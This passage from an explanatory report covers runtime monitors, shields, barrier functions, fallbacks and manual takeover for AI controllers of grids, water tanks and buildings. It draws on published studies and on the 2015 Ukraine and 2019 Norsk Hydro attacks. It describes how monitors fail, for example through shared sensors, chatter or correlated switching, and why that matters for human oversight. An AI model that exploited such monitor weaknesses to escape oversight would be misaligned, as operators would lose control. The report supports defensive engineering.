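where $r$ is the fastest possible rise, $t_b$ the time the backup needs, $\Delta$ the time between checks and $e$ the largest sensor error. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the same approach for systems with more variables. Engineers first find the recoverable states, from which the fallback can keep the system safe indefinitely. They then shrink this set by a margin based on the maximum rate of change and the time between checks.

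A state can be within the limits and still not be recoverable. At 9.5 metres the tank hasn't overflowed, but if the water is rising at full speed, the backup pump can no longer prevent an overflow. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles an hour, two feet from a wall.

A fixed switching level wastes space in gentle rain. If the water could rise by only 0.1 metres a minute, an accurate and continuous monitor could leave the AI in control until 9.8 metres. The monitor can do this by simulating what would happen if the fallback took over now. Hobbs and colleagues explain that engineers can also calculate the safe states in advance, which leaves less to compute during operation but becomes intractable for complex systems. Simulation during operation copes better with complexity, but it depends on an accurate model, and its errors tend to grow over longer forecasts.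 In the tank, relying on a forecast of gentle rain would be dangerous if a cloudburst came in the next two minutes.

Another variant removes the need to verify the fallback in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021), the fallback supplies a complete plan for reaching safety at every step. The monitor accepts the AI's next command only if a safe plan would remain available afterwards. Otherwise it carries out the last plan that passed the check. In one case study, neural networks steering groups of F-16s sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions, provided that the monitor and its model of the aircraft were correct.

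Monitors can also intervene too readily. Auto GCAS's designers asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. From these tests, they decided the program should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained. One pilot said a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. A water company may likewise turn off a monitor that interrupts its AI every week for no good reason.

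### Shields and barrier functions

A shield replaces individual unsafe actions and leaves the AI in control. For example, when the AI proposes to disconnect a power line, the shield predicts whether any other line would overload. If so, it substitutes a safer action, and the AI chooses again at the next step.

A barrier function is a way to keep the plant inside a safe set with corrections that are as small as possible. Engineers choose a function $h$ that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For the tank, $h=10-L$, where $L$ is the water level. At each moment, a filter looks for the command $u$ closest to the AI's command $u_{\text{AI}}$ that doesn't let $h$ fall too quickly:

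$$\min_u\ \|u-u_{\text{AI}}\|^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha h$$

With $\alpha=0.25$ per minute, the water may rise by at most 0.5 metres a minute when the level is 8 metres, 0.25 at 9 metres and 0.05 at 9.8 metres. The filter speeds up the pump a little more as the water approaches the top. This assumes the pump responds at once and can keep up with the inflow. If the pump is too weak, no command satisfies the condition.

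Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026) found this limit when they tested such a filter on simulated grids in *Power System CBFs*. They used it with conventional controllers, but it can also be placed around a learned policy. When demand on a 39-bus grid rose by 15%, the filter reduced the worst voltage violation by a factor of about 5.6 but could not eliminate it within the limits on its commands. When demand rose by 20%, the simulated grid collapsed without the filter but not with it. On a smaller grid with four generators, losing one generator pushed frequency outside its limits even with the filter, although the filter reduced the violation by about a quarter on the paper's measure.

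A barrier function therefore guarantees that limits will be kept only while the equipment has enough power to enforce them. In a severe emergency it may still help a great deal, as it did in the 20% test, but engineers can't count on it to keep every limit.

### A grid experiment with a safety shield

In April 2026, Malik's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* tested a safety shield around learned controllers on simulated grids. The controllers could do nothing or disconnect one line at a time. A single "flat" policy chose these actions directly. In the hierarchical design, a learned policy proposed how the grid should be connected, and a lower layer carried out the proposal. The shield simulated each proposed action one step ahead and replaced it with doing nothing if the simulation predicted that a line would exceed 98% of its thermal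 limit.

Malik trained the controllers on a 14-bus grid and tested them on the same grid with a line forced out of service. Each of the 20 episodes lasted at most 200 steps.

| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading | Average vetoes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat policy | 50.35 | 121% | 0 |
| Flat policy with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical policy with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

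The shield, a simple check, roughly tripled the flat policy's survival time, but the average peak loading was still above the limit. A shield that replaces bad actions with no action can't relieve a line that the original outage has already overloaded.

The hierarchical policy did best, but the shield may have contributed little, since it intervened only about once every four episodes. Malik didn't report results for an unshielded hierarchical policy in this test, which would have separated the shield's effect from the policy's. Without a forced outage, the shield helped less, raising the flat policy's average survival over 30 episodes from 164 steps to 188.

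Malik also moved the controllers to a 118-bus grid without retraining them. All four versions, including the flat policy with no shield, survived the full 200 steps. Peak loading was 88% for that policy and 87% for the hierarchical one with a shield, so this test was too easy to show that the shield improved survival.

The simulator normally uses five-minute steps, so 200 steps cover less than 17 hours, compared with three weeks in Dmitruka and Freivalds's tests on a similar grid. A more serious limitation is that the shield predicts only one step ahead. Disconnecting a line at 4 p.m. could leave every other line within its limit at 4:05 but still overload one of them when demand peaks at 6. The shield also made its predictions with the same simulator that ran the test, whereas a control room has only an approximate model of its grid. Malik acknowledges that overloads can develop later and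 that a real grid would need a fast, reliable substitute for the simulator.

The paper is also inconsistent about what the shield does after a veto. One passage says it searches for the closest safe action, and another says it does nothing. The results are encouraging but preliminary, and they support using a shield with a good policy more than using one to compensate for a bad policy.

### Proving a neural controller safe in advance

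A neural controller would have less need of a fallback if engineers could prove that it always keeps the plant in safe states. One way to attempt this proof starts with a box that contains every possible initial state. Software then calculates a new box that contains every state the plant could reach one step later, given the network's control actions, and repeats this for each later step. If none of the boxes contains an unsafe state, the controller is safe over those steps. The boxes also include states the plant can't reach, so a box that contains an unsafe state doesn't prove that the controller is dangerous.

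*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) shows what this method can currently do on 12 standard test problems. In eight of them, the controller met its safety requirement, and the tool proved this for six. No competing tool solved the remaining two. In the other four problems, the controller didn't meet its requirement, so the tool could only calculate where the system might go. The six systems with proofs had at most six state variables, such as positions and speeds, and their networks had up to 500 neurons.

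One tool proved in half a second that a car with neural cruise control keeps a safe distance behind a vehicle that brakes sharply, but the proof covers only five seconds of driving. The tool failed on a small drone with 12 state variables and on a spacecraft with only four, so the number of variables isn't the only difficulty.

Related methods for finding a proof that holds indefinitely also work only on small systems. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) describes how to train networks with guarantees for systems of up to five dimensions. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) tests a ring of up to eight connected units and calls verification in high dimensions an open challenge. A realistic grid model has several variables for each generator, so even ten generators exceed the sizes tested.

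Engineers can verify much larger neural networks if they leave out the plant's response. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, trained networks to choose economical operating points for grids of 57 to 793 buses. The largest network had three hidden layers of 250 neurons each. The team calculated how far each network could exceed the grid's limits for any demand in the range they considered, including cases that a random test would probably miss. For the networks that set generator output and voltage, training against the worst cases cut the largest violation of generators' power limits by at least 55%. It also removed generator-voltage violations on the 118-bus grid, but on other grids they could still reach 0.1 of nominal voltage, which is as wide as the whole permitted band on many grids.

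These bounds apply to one decision at a time, so they don't show what happens when the grid responds and the neural network acts again, which is where a closed-loop controller can go wrong. The team used the verification software α,β-CROWN, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how to apply it to closed loops, so researchers may eventually be able to combine the two kinds of proof. Albustami and colleagues obtained closed-loop guarantees for their filter on the 39-bus grid, but with conventional controllers and for mild disturbances such as a 2% rise in demand. For now, a proof is realistic for a neural network that runs one pump, but a regional voltage controller still needs a monitor and a fallback.

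### Where fallback goes wrong

The most basic problem is that the monitor can depend on the same sensors or models as the AI. If both use a level sensor that reads a metre too low, the monitor will switch at a true level of 9.8 metres instead of 8.8, and the tank will overflow. Likewise, if the AI was trained on a simulator in which air-conditioner motors recover too quickly, a monitor that uses the same simulator will miss the resulting mistakes.

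The monitor and the AI may also share a computer. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) warns that an operating system crash can stop the monitor or the fallback, which voids the safety guarantee. Hobbs and colleagues recommend checking that each component still sends a regular "heartbeat" signal and that incoming data are plausible. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) favours different algorithms or kinds of sensor over identical copies. In the tank, a mechanical float that starts the backup pump directly at 8.8 metres would still work if the AI's sensor, computer and network connection all failed.

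Even a prompt switch doesn't help if there is no safe state to switch to. A factory robot can stop, but if a drinking-water pump stops, the taps eventually run dry, and a robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane becomes an obstacle. For aircraft that can't stop in mid-air, Hobbs and colleagues describe designs in which the fallback flies in a safe circle. The grid equivalent would be a conventional controller that holds voltage steady, perhaps at higher cost, for as long as the AI is unavailable. In their joint guidance, CISA and its partners tell operators to have failsafes, but for essential services the failsafe has to keep the service running rather than shut it down.

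The fallback can also become outdated. Suppose wear means the backup pump needs three minutes to take effect instead of two. With the old switching level of 8.8 metres, the water could reach 10.5 metres before then. Engineers could detect this by periodically running the plant on its fallback and measuring how long recovery takes.

A less obvious version of this problem occurs when the AI performs well. Suppose two parallel lines normally run at 50% of capacity, which satisfies the N-1 rule. If an AI controller can reroute power within seconds, the operator might run both at 60%. If one line then failed, the other would be at 120% until the AI rerouted the excess. The slower conventional controller couldn't do that in time, so the grid's normal state would already be outside the set of states from which the fallback can recover.

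*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) proposes having several fallbacks and choosing among them according to the situation. This widens the range of conditions from which the plant can recover. But each added fallback needs verification and maintenance, and the monitor has to choose the right one.

Finally, the plant may switch back and forth between controllers. If the monitor returns control to the AI as soon as the tank is below 8.8 metres, the AI may let the water rise again at once, and the pump will start and stop every few seconds. This rapid switching, called chatter, wears out equipment and can make the plant unstable even when both controllers are stable on their own. Suppose each handover makes a voltage deviation 1.5 times as large, and whichever controller is running then halves the deviation every minute.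 The deviation shrinks if the plant switches every two minutes, but grows by about 6% with each switch if it switches every 30 seconds.

The usual remedy is to return control at a lower level, such as 7 metres, or to keep the fallback in control for a minimum time. Hobbs and colleagues call a fallback "latched" if it stays in control until a separate condition is met, such as a person's approval. They also present barrier functions as a way to avoid chatter, because the corrections are gradual. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction* partly disagrees, citing chatter in safety filters as a reason to prefer Simplex. Both can be right, because a filter that is smooth in theory may still jump when a computer updates it at intervals.

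A conventional PID fallback can give an extreme command as soon as it takes over if its integral term has kept growing while the AI was in control. Engineers prevent this by continually adjusting the idle controller so that its output matches the command the plant is receiving.

### When many sites fall back together

Fallbacks can cause a correlated event, as they did when Virginia's data centres switched to backup power together. Suppose AI controllers run the cooling in 2,000 large buildings and hold each building to 0.5 megawatts on a hot afternoon. The fallback is an ordinary thermostat, under which each building draws 0.8 megawatts. If a weather service that all the controllers rely on goes down, every monitor will correctly switch its building to the thermostat, and demand will jump by 600 megawatts.

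The jump in demand can grow if the monitors respond to conditions on the grid. For instance, a monitor might switch its building from the AI to the thermostat when the grid's frequency is unusually low, because the AI never trained on such conditions. The extra demand would lower the frequency further and cause more monitors to switch. Together, the fallbacks would make the emergency worse even though each building remained safe and comfortable.

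The simplest defence is to stagger the switches. If each building waits for a random time between zero and $T$ before it changes its demand, the total rises at an average rate of $N\Delta P/T$, where $N$ is the number of buildings and $\Delta P$ is the increase at each one. To keep the rise below a rate $R$ that the grid can follow, the delays must spread over at least

$$T=\frac{N\,\Delta P}{R}$$

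If the grid can follow 60 megawatts a minute, $T$ is ten minutes. Random delays need no communication between buildings, which is useful if a network failure caused the problem. But the delays must differ, and identical controllers that start their random-number generators from the same value will all wait the same length of time.

A ten-minute delay rarely matters in a building, which warms slowly, but a storm-water tank cannot wait if its monitor switches at the last safe moment. To allow for a random delay of up to four minutes, the monitor would have to switch at 6.8 metres instead of 8.8, and the AI would lose the use of another two metres of storage. Designers therefore have to decide on the delay before they set the switching level.

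Where the process allows it, the fallback can instead take control at once and change the output gradually. Each thermostat could start from the AI's last setting of 0.5 megawatts and move to 0.8 over ten minutes. A trusted controller would run the building throughout, and demand on the grid would rise just as gradually.

Engineers need to simulate the whole fleet in fallback, because tests of single sites won't show whether the stagger is long enough. Existing grid studies cover part of this problem. *How suboptimal is my stochastic network controller allowed to be?* (2026) analyses simple conventional generator controllers on 39-bus and 118-bus grids after a severe loss of load. It calculates how far their performance could be from the best possible, which would help an operator judge whether a basic controller is good enough. But the model leaves out protective relays and voltage changes,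 and high voltage caused the second wave of disconnections in Virginia.

### Returning control to the AI

Returning to AI control can be more disruptive than the original switch. After an hour on thermostats, the 2,000 buildings may be cooler than the AI's target. If every AI controller resumed at the same moment, each might turn its cooling off, and demand would fall by as much as 1,600 megawatts, compared with the original jump of 600. If that drop disturbed the grid enough to trigger the monitors again, the whole fleet could start alternating between AI and fallback, as a single pump does when its monitor uses the same level for switching and returning.

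The American connection standard IEEE 1547 deals with a similar problem for solar inverters and batteries, whether or not they use AI. After an outage, they wait until voltage and frequency have been normal for a set time, five minutes by default, and then raise their output gradually. Small installations can use a random delay instead.

AI controllers need an additional check because the cause of the failure may still be present. An operator could first return 20 of the 2,000 buildings to AI control and watch them through a hot afternoon. If a bad update caused the failure and the repair hasn't worked, those 20 would fall back again and add only 6 megawatts of demand. If they run normally, the operator could return 200, and later the rest in groups. If the update is suspect, the first group can go back to the previous version of the network.

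This requires fallbacks that stay latched until someone releases them, since monitors that release them automatically would return every site to AI control as soon as local conditions looked normal. The fallbacks also need to be able to run for days. A thermostat can do that, but a two-hour reserve battery cannot, so its operator would have to bring back the AI before knowing why it failed or find people to run the equipment by hand.

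## Can people take over by hand?

People can still run much infrastructure by hand, but usually with lower output and many more staff. Field crews in Ukraine restored power by hand within hours in 2015, and an aluminium company kept most of its plants working manually for weeks in 2019. Neither case involved an AI controller, and both depended on switches, paper records and experienced people, which a site designed around AI may not have.

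### What manual operation requires

Manual operation can mean that a control-room operator overrides one action, such as a command to disconnect a transformer, while the automation handles everything else. It can also mean that crews run the sites themselves for days, opening valves and closing breakers by hand and reporting readings by radio.

| What people need | To override one action | To run sites by hand for days |
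|---|---|---|
| Time | Seconds or minutes before the harm occurs | Enough to reach every site |
| Controls | An override that the AI can't block | Switches and gauges that work without the AI or the network |
| Staff | One alert operator | Several shifts at each site |
| Procedures | Clear authority to intervene | Current diagrams, settings and contact lists, preferably on paper |
| Picture of the plant | What the AI is doing and what the plant needs | Reliable local readings, shared between sites |

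There is often too little time for a crew to reach a site and take over by hand. If the level in a storm-water tank rises by 0.5 metres a minute, for example, the tank goes from 8 metres to overflowing at 10 metres in four minutes. An operator in the control room could start another pump in that time, but a crew half an hour's drive away could not. Remote sites therefore need an automatic fallback to keep the plant safe until people arrive.

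Running sites by hand also takes many more staff. Keeping one person at a site around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. A water company with 100 pumping stations may have needed only a few people in a control room before, but would need 420 to staff every station, before allowing for holidays and illness.

If an AI controller has been running power lines closer to their limits than a slower fallback could manage, people may also have to reduce the load before they can run the grid safely by hand.

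### Practice and loss of skill

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic account of why automation makes people worse at taking over. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including abnormal events that nobody could specify in advance. Operators therefore still have to handle the hardest cases, but without the routine work that used to give them practice.

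Bainbridge cites studies of operators who had to move a process to a new level. Experienced operators did it smoothly with few actions, while inexperienced ones made the process swing around the target. After years of only watching a screen, a formerly experienced operator may control the process like a beginner. The swings are then hard to interpret, because they could come from the original fault or from the operator's corrections.

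An operator also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly can't prepare this way. Monitoring is a poor substitute, because after about half an hour even motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens.

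Bainbridge's remedies include a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, if that isn't possible, practice on a simulator. Simulators can't reproduce unforeseen faults, so training has to cover general strategies as well as set responses. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they get the least practice. Bainbridge also reported a worry that the first automated plants were relying on people who had learned to run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills.

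"Ironies of Automation" (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, is about conventional automation in process plants and cockpits, but one of its points applies more strongly to an opaque controller. Bainbridge argued that if operators must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to decide by methods and at a speed that they can follow, even if another method would work better.

Experiments broadly support her. A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 studies comparing degrees of automation, from systems that sort information to systems that choose an action and carry it out. More automation was associated with better routine performance (a rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1), but with worse performance when the automation failed and people had to do the task themselves (−0.34). People's awareness of the situation also tended to decline with more automation (−0.29).

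The damage seemed greatest when automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions. The correlation between crossing that boundary and performance after a failure was −0.90, although apparently only two of the six relevant experiments measured this. If the boundary is real, it matters for advisory use, because an AI that recommends a single action has crossed it even if a person formally decides.

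Most of the participants were students doing simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they consider fundamentally different from simple ones. In 2020 they reported that studies with professional operators in a realistic nuclear simulator had not shown the expected trade-off. The size of the effect in a real control room is therefore uncertain.

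Some evidence suggests that mental skills fade before manual ones. Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator in 2014 and found that their hand-flying had held up fairly well. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. A drill in which grid operators only practise throwing switches could miss the same weakness.

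Newer studies suggest that AI can help people while it is working, but may make them worse at doing the job without it. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) had 47 people run a simulated chemical plant, and found that AI decision support could reduce their perceived workload and improve their awareness of the situation. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help doctors find growths. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Differences in patients or workload could explain part of the fall, because the examinations were not randomly assigned. But these doctors still did some examinations unaided, whereas a grid operator might go for months without controlling anything by hand.

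### When requests outrun staff

Even skilled staff can fall behind when many machines need help at the same time. In an invented example, a company has 800 AI-controlled units that request human help when their confidence is low. On an ordinary day, the units send 80 requests an hour in total, and the staff can handle 160.

A storm then raises requests to 1,600 an hour. Each unit now asks twice an hour instead of once every ten hours. After one hour the staff have answered 160 requests and 1,440 are waiting. Clearing those takes nine more hours even if no new requests arrive. In general, if requests arrive at a rate $\lambda$ during a crisis of length $T$, staff can handle $\mu$, and requests then fall to $\lambda_0$, the time needed to clear the backlog is

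$$t=\frac{(\lambda-\mu)\,T}{\mu-\lambda_0}$$

If the usual 80 requests an hour continue after the storm, $t$ is 18 hours. Waymo's remote staff fell behind in a similar way during the San Francisco blackout.

The company would need ten times as many staff to keep up with the storm, and most of them would have nothing to do on other days. It would be cheaper to reduce the number of requests. If nine out of ten units could take a safe action without asking, the remaining 160 requests an hour would just match the staff's capacity. Software could also group requests that have the same cause, so that one answer serves a hundred units, but a wrong answer would then affect all of them. If neither is possible, staff at least need to see the most urgent requests first.

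### Ukraine's substations in 2015

On 23 December 2015, an attack on three Ukrainian electricity distributors cut off about 225,000 customers, according to an official US statement quoted in Tripwire's *U.S. ICS-CERT Confirms Cyber Intrusions Behind Ukraine Power Outages* (2016). Dispatchers could not rely on their control systems to restore power remotely. SANS, a security-training organisation, reports that field staff went to the substations, switched them to manual mode and reclosed the breakers.

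Power was back within three to six hours. One distributor, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30 substations in the middle of the afternoon, cutting power to 80,000 customers, and had reconnected everyone by 6.56 p.m. But manual operation continued after power returned, and about two months later all three companies were still working under constraints. Keeping even one person at each of Kyivoblenergo's 30 substations around the clock would have taken about 126 people.

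The crews' job was fairly simple because they were closing breakers on an otherwise intact network. SANS points out that a distribution grid without its SCADA system generally keeps delivering power until something changes its state. People therefore had to act only at particular moments. AI controllers are most useful on the kind of grid that needs a new voltage setting every few minutes because solar output keeps changing, and that kind of grid would be much harder to run by telephone.

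### Norsk Hydro's plants in 2019

Norsk Hydro, one of the world's largest aluminium producers, lost most of its office computer systems in an attack on 19 March 2019. The company had 35,000 employees and 170 plants, and its workforce used pen and paper for the first few days (Briggs, 2019, *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*). According to the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*, most factories could keep running for a while because production did not depend directly on the office network, but they had no access to customer lists or order books. Most of the company went without its usual computers for six to eight weeks.

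The worst-affected business, Extruded Solutions, shapes aluminium into parts for cars and buildings. Its recovery was quick at first and then slower:

| Date | Three main extrusion units | Building Systems unit |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March | About 50% (figure for the whole business) | Included in the 50% |
| 26 March | 70–80% of normal output | Almost at a standstill |
| 28 March | 80–85% | 40–50% |

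The first figure comes from Insurance Journal (2019), the second row from an update by Hydro and the third from Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 28*. Extruded Solutions sold 333,000 tonnes in the first quarter, 8% less than a year earlier, according to Hydro's *Operational and market update, first quarter 2019* (2019). The attack caused only part of the fall, because the company had already planned to sell somewhat less, but it also affected only the last 13 days of the quarter. Hydro puts the attack's total cost at about 800 million Norwegian kroner. Its other businesses kept production close to normal with a lot of extra manual work.

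The company found people for that work wherever it could. At one plant, salespeople whose computers no longer worked put on safety gear and carried paper orders to the factory floor, according to BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom*. Retired employees who knew the old paper system volunteered to come back.

Recent printouts made a large difference. A sales manager at a Belgian plant had printed the whole order book hours before the company discovered the attack, and the plant ran almost normally. Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber-attack* describes a team in Hamburg that had a printed list of its 16,000 spare parts. Elsewhere, staff searched wastepaper baskets for customer details that someone might have printed.

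Norsk Hydro mainly lost information, and most of its machines still had working controls. Its experience is therefore better evidence about procedures and staffing than about running a process after the controller fails. A company that lost an AI controller would probably still have its order records but might be unable to hold a furnace at the right temperature.

### What newer sites may lack

Some of Norsk Hydro's machines were already difficult to run by hand. A senior manager, Halvor Molland, told the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority that automation had gone so far that no current worker had ever operated them manually, though retired workers knew how. "A few too many buttons are removed," he said, and the company concluded that it made sense to restore some manual controls. A new plant that has always been automatic has no retired manual operators to call, and it may never have had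 manual controls.

The Ukrainian companies also benefited from older equipment. According to an account published by Senator Jim Risch's office (2017), reliance on manual technology lessened the impact. Senator Angus King thought the United States might copy this approach. SANS warns that utilities that rely more on automation may be unable to restore large parts of their systems by hand.

King and Risch responded with the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act, which set up research into isolating the most important grid equipment from digital controls. Security Today's *Senate Passes Bill To Explore 'Analog' Solutions to Securing America's Energy Grid* (2019) describes a two-year pilot with the US national laboratories that would consider manual procedures, among other methods. Fairley, in *Unplugging From Digital Controls to Safeguard Power Grids*, calls the approach "radically 'retro'". Congress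 enacted the legislation in December 2019 as part of a defence bill. The act concerned attacks on ordinary digital controls, but a breaker that people can operate by hand is just as useful when a learned controller fails.

Manual valves need maintenance, and crews have to take time from other work to practise on them. A water company with a hundred stations might reasonably keep hand controls at the ten that supply hospitals and low-lying districts, and accept that the other ninety will stop if the controller fails.

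### Laws, plans and drills

As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) would have required anyone who used AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable it and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". Operators would also have had to test a plan for running the facility without the AI and review that plan every year.

The Montana Legislature dropped both duties before it passed the act; MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports the removal of the first. The final text requires only a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as NIST's. An operator may write the policy after switching the AI on, and a plan prepared under federal requirements also satisfies the requirement. The duty covers only AI that makes or substantially influences a "consequential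 decision". The act does not define that term, so it is unclear whether the duty covers a controller that opens and closes valves all day.

The EU AI Act goes further by requiring that people be able to oversee and stop a high-risk system. But these duties have been postponed, and they don't require an operator to show that crews could run the plant after stopping the system. A stop button can formally satisfy a demand for human control even if nobody knows what to do after pressing it.

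Grid operators rehearse emergencies, but mostly with their computers still working. A NERC standard, EOP-008, requires transmission operators to be able to move to backup control facilities within two hours if they lose a control centre, and to test the backup for at least two hours every year. The backup is another set of computers, which might run the same AI. Another standard, EOP-005, covers recovery from a blackout and requires at least two hours of training every two years for field workers with special switching tasks in the recovery plan. Many utilities probably train for longer, but two hours is little preparation for running substations by hand for a week.

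*Strategy for Cyber-Physical Resilience* (2024), a report by the US president's council of science advisers (PCAST), proposes a more demanding test. Each sector would define the minimum service it must deliver even when its systems fail. For example, no more than 50,000 people should be without a service such as water or electricity for more than seven days. Operators would then measure how much of that minimum they could supply under local manual control, and how often they practise doing so. They would also run their physical equipment for at least 24 hours without SCADA.

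Such tests would reveal missing switches and out-of-date diagrams. However, a 24-hour exercise needs only one set of shifts, and volunteers can keep up the extra effort for that long. Norsk Hydro's disruption lasted more than forty times as long. PCAST's proposals are also only recommendations, with voluntary reporting and no required scores. They cover digital control in general, so an operator would have to add the case in which SCADA works but the AI using it gives bad commands.

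### Human approval at machine speed

Sharma and Pursiainen propose "bounded autonomy", which assigns their four modes of oversight to particular tasks. AI could supervise steady operation while a person watches. When restoring service after an outage or reconfiguring a network, the AI would need a person's approval before each high-consequence action. In an unexpected crisis, people would set the goals and limits. A single system might switch between modes as conditions change.

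Sharma and Pursiainen's main reason is that AI handles the kinds of variation it was trained on but may act unpredictably in a novel crisis. They don't assume that people will always do better, because stress and too much information narrow attention and worsen judgement. They therefore also call for simulator training and for software that shows operators only what matters.

The objection is that approval can become a formality when a system acts faster than people can think. Suppose each of the 800 units in the staffing example proposes one action every five minutes, or 9,600 an hour in total. An operator who takes two minutes to check an action can handle 30 an hour, so checking every action would require 320 operators at a time. A single operator would have less than 0.4 seconds for each action and could do little except press "approve".

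Bainbridge raised the same difficulty in 1983. If a computer considers more factors than a person can, and does it faster, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. People can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" when the operator has installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, since it is unclear how the same judgement could decide which results to accept.

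Sharma and Pursiainen partly avoid the problem by leaving the fastest tasks to automation, including actions to stop a cascading electrical failure. Those actions are also some of the most consequential on a grid, so their scheme requires a person's approval for high-consequence decisions only when there is time to give it. When there isn't, people have to decide in advance what an AI may do, such as which customers it may disconnect and how many at once.

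Bainbridge thought that failures that develop within seconds required a reliable automatic response, however expensive. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she advised against building the plant.

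## Does wider use of AI controllers make very large failures more likely?

Wider use of AI controllers could make very large failures more likely even as it makes failures rarer overall. The risk depends largely on whether operators use the improvement to run the grid closer to its limits, which leaves less margin when something goes wrong. Blackout records show that very large failures account for much of the total harm. But the best-studied records come from grids without AI controllers, so they can't show whether these controllers make such failures more likely.

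### What a joint failure would have to cost

Systemic risk is the risk that failures spread or coincide until one or more entire infrastructures stop working. The average failure rate is a poor measure of it, because the rate is the same whether ten controllers fail on different days or all at once.

In the earlier comparison of ten conventional and ten AI controllers, the AI controllers failed a tenth as often, but all ten failed together five times as often. To see which fleet is better, let each separate failure cost one unit and the failure of all ten together cost $L$ units. The conventional fleet has an average of 0.0099 separate failures a day, and the AI fleet has 0.0005. The two fleets have the same expected loss when

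$$0.0099+0.00001L=0.0005+0.00005L$$

which gives $L=235$. Ten separate failures cost only 10 units, so a joint failure would have to do more than 23 times as much damage as the same failures on different days before the conventional fleet became the better choice.

| Cost of a joint failure, in units | Expected loss in 1,000 days, conventional fleet | Expected loss in 1,000 days, AI fleet |
|---|---|---|
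| 10 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| 32 | 10.2 | 2.1 |
| 235 | 12.3 | 12.3 |
| 1,000 | 19.9 | 50.5 |

The break-even cost is very sensitive to $\beta$, the share of each controller's failure probability that comes from a common cause. It would be 910 units if $\beta$ for the AI controllers were 0.2 instead of 0.5, and 110 if every AI failure were shared. An operator who doesn't know $\beta$ therefore can't tell which fleet has the lower expected loss unless the cost of a joint failure is clearly very low or catastrophic.

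Expected loss may also be the wrong standard for a catastrophe. People insure their houses even though the premiums exceed their expected loss, and a government might similarly accept more small outages to avoid a slight chance of a national blackout.

### Why failures cost more when they happen together

When one region loses power, its neighbours can send electricity, repair crews and spare transformers, but if ten regions fail at once, each gets less help. Most power stations also need electricity from outside to restart, so a region whose neighbours are still running recovers sooner. During an outage, the batteries at mobile-phone masts run down and hospital generators use up their fuel, so each extra hour can do more harm than the last.

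Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016) roughly estimate this effect in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*. They assume that a blackout's direct cost is proportional to the energy that customers don't receive, which is the load lost multiplied by the duration. In North American data, the duration of large blackouts grows roughly with the square root of the load lost, $s$, so their cost is roughly proportional to $s^{1.5}$.

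By this estimate, a joint failure in ten equal regions would cause a loss of $10^{1.5}$, or about 32 units. That is far below 235, and the AI fleet's expected loss would be about a fifth of the conventional fleet's. To reach 235 units with only ten regions, the loss would have to grow with size to the power of about 2.4.

But a joint failure might start a cascade that spreads beyond the ten regions. If 38 equal regions blacked out, the same formula would give a cost of about 235 units. The estimate also leaves out indirect costs, which Carreras and colleagues say can be very large. So the case for the AI fleet depends heavily on whether the rest of the grid can withstand the loss of all ten controllers.

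### How common very large blackouts are

Blackout sizes have a heavy tail, which means that extreme events are much more common than they would be under many familiar probability distributions. The tail often follows an approximate power law. Above some minimum size $x_0$, the probability that a blackout is larger than $x$ is

$$P(S>x)=\left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha=1$, a blackout ten times as large is a tenth as frequent. Carreras and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ at 0.98 for the power lost in blackouts on the western North American grid between 1984 and 2006, none of which involved an AI controller.

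At the rates in that record, there would be about 810 blackouts larger than 100 megawatts in 200 years, 243 larger than 1,000 and 18 larger than 10,000. The largest kind would therefore happen about once every 11 years. An exponential distribution fitted to the first two figures would predict fewer than one blackout of that size in 100,000 years. A planner who treated failures as independent could similarly underestimate how often very large ones happen.

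The largest blackouts also account for most of the total cost. If cost grows with size to the power of 1.5 and $\alpha$ is 1, each tenfold range of blackout sizes has about three times the expected cost of the range below it. In the western data, blackouts above 1,000 megawatts had about 12 times the expected cost of those between 100 and 1,000. When Carreras and colleagues assumed instead that cost was proportional to the load lost, the larger blackouts still had more than twice the expected cost of the smaller ones.

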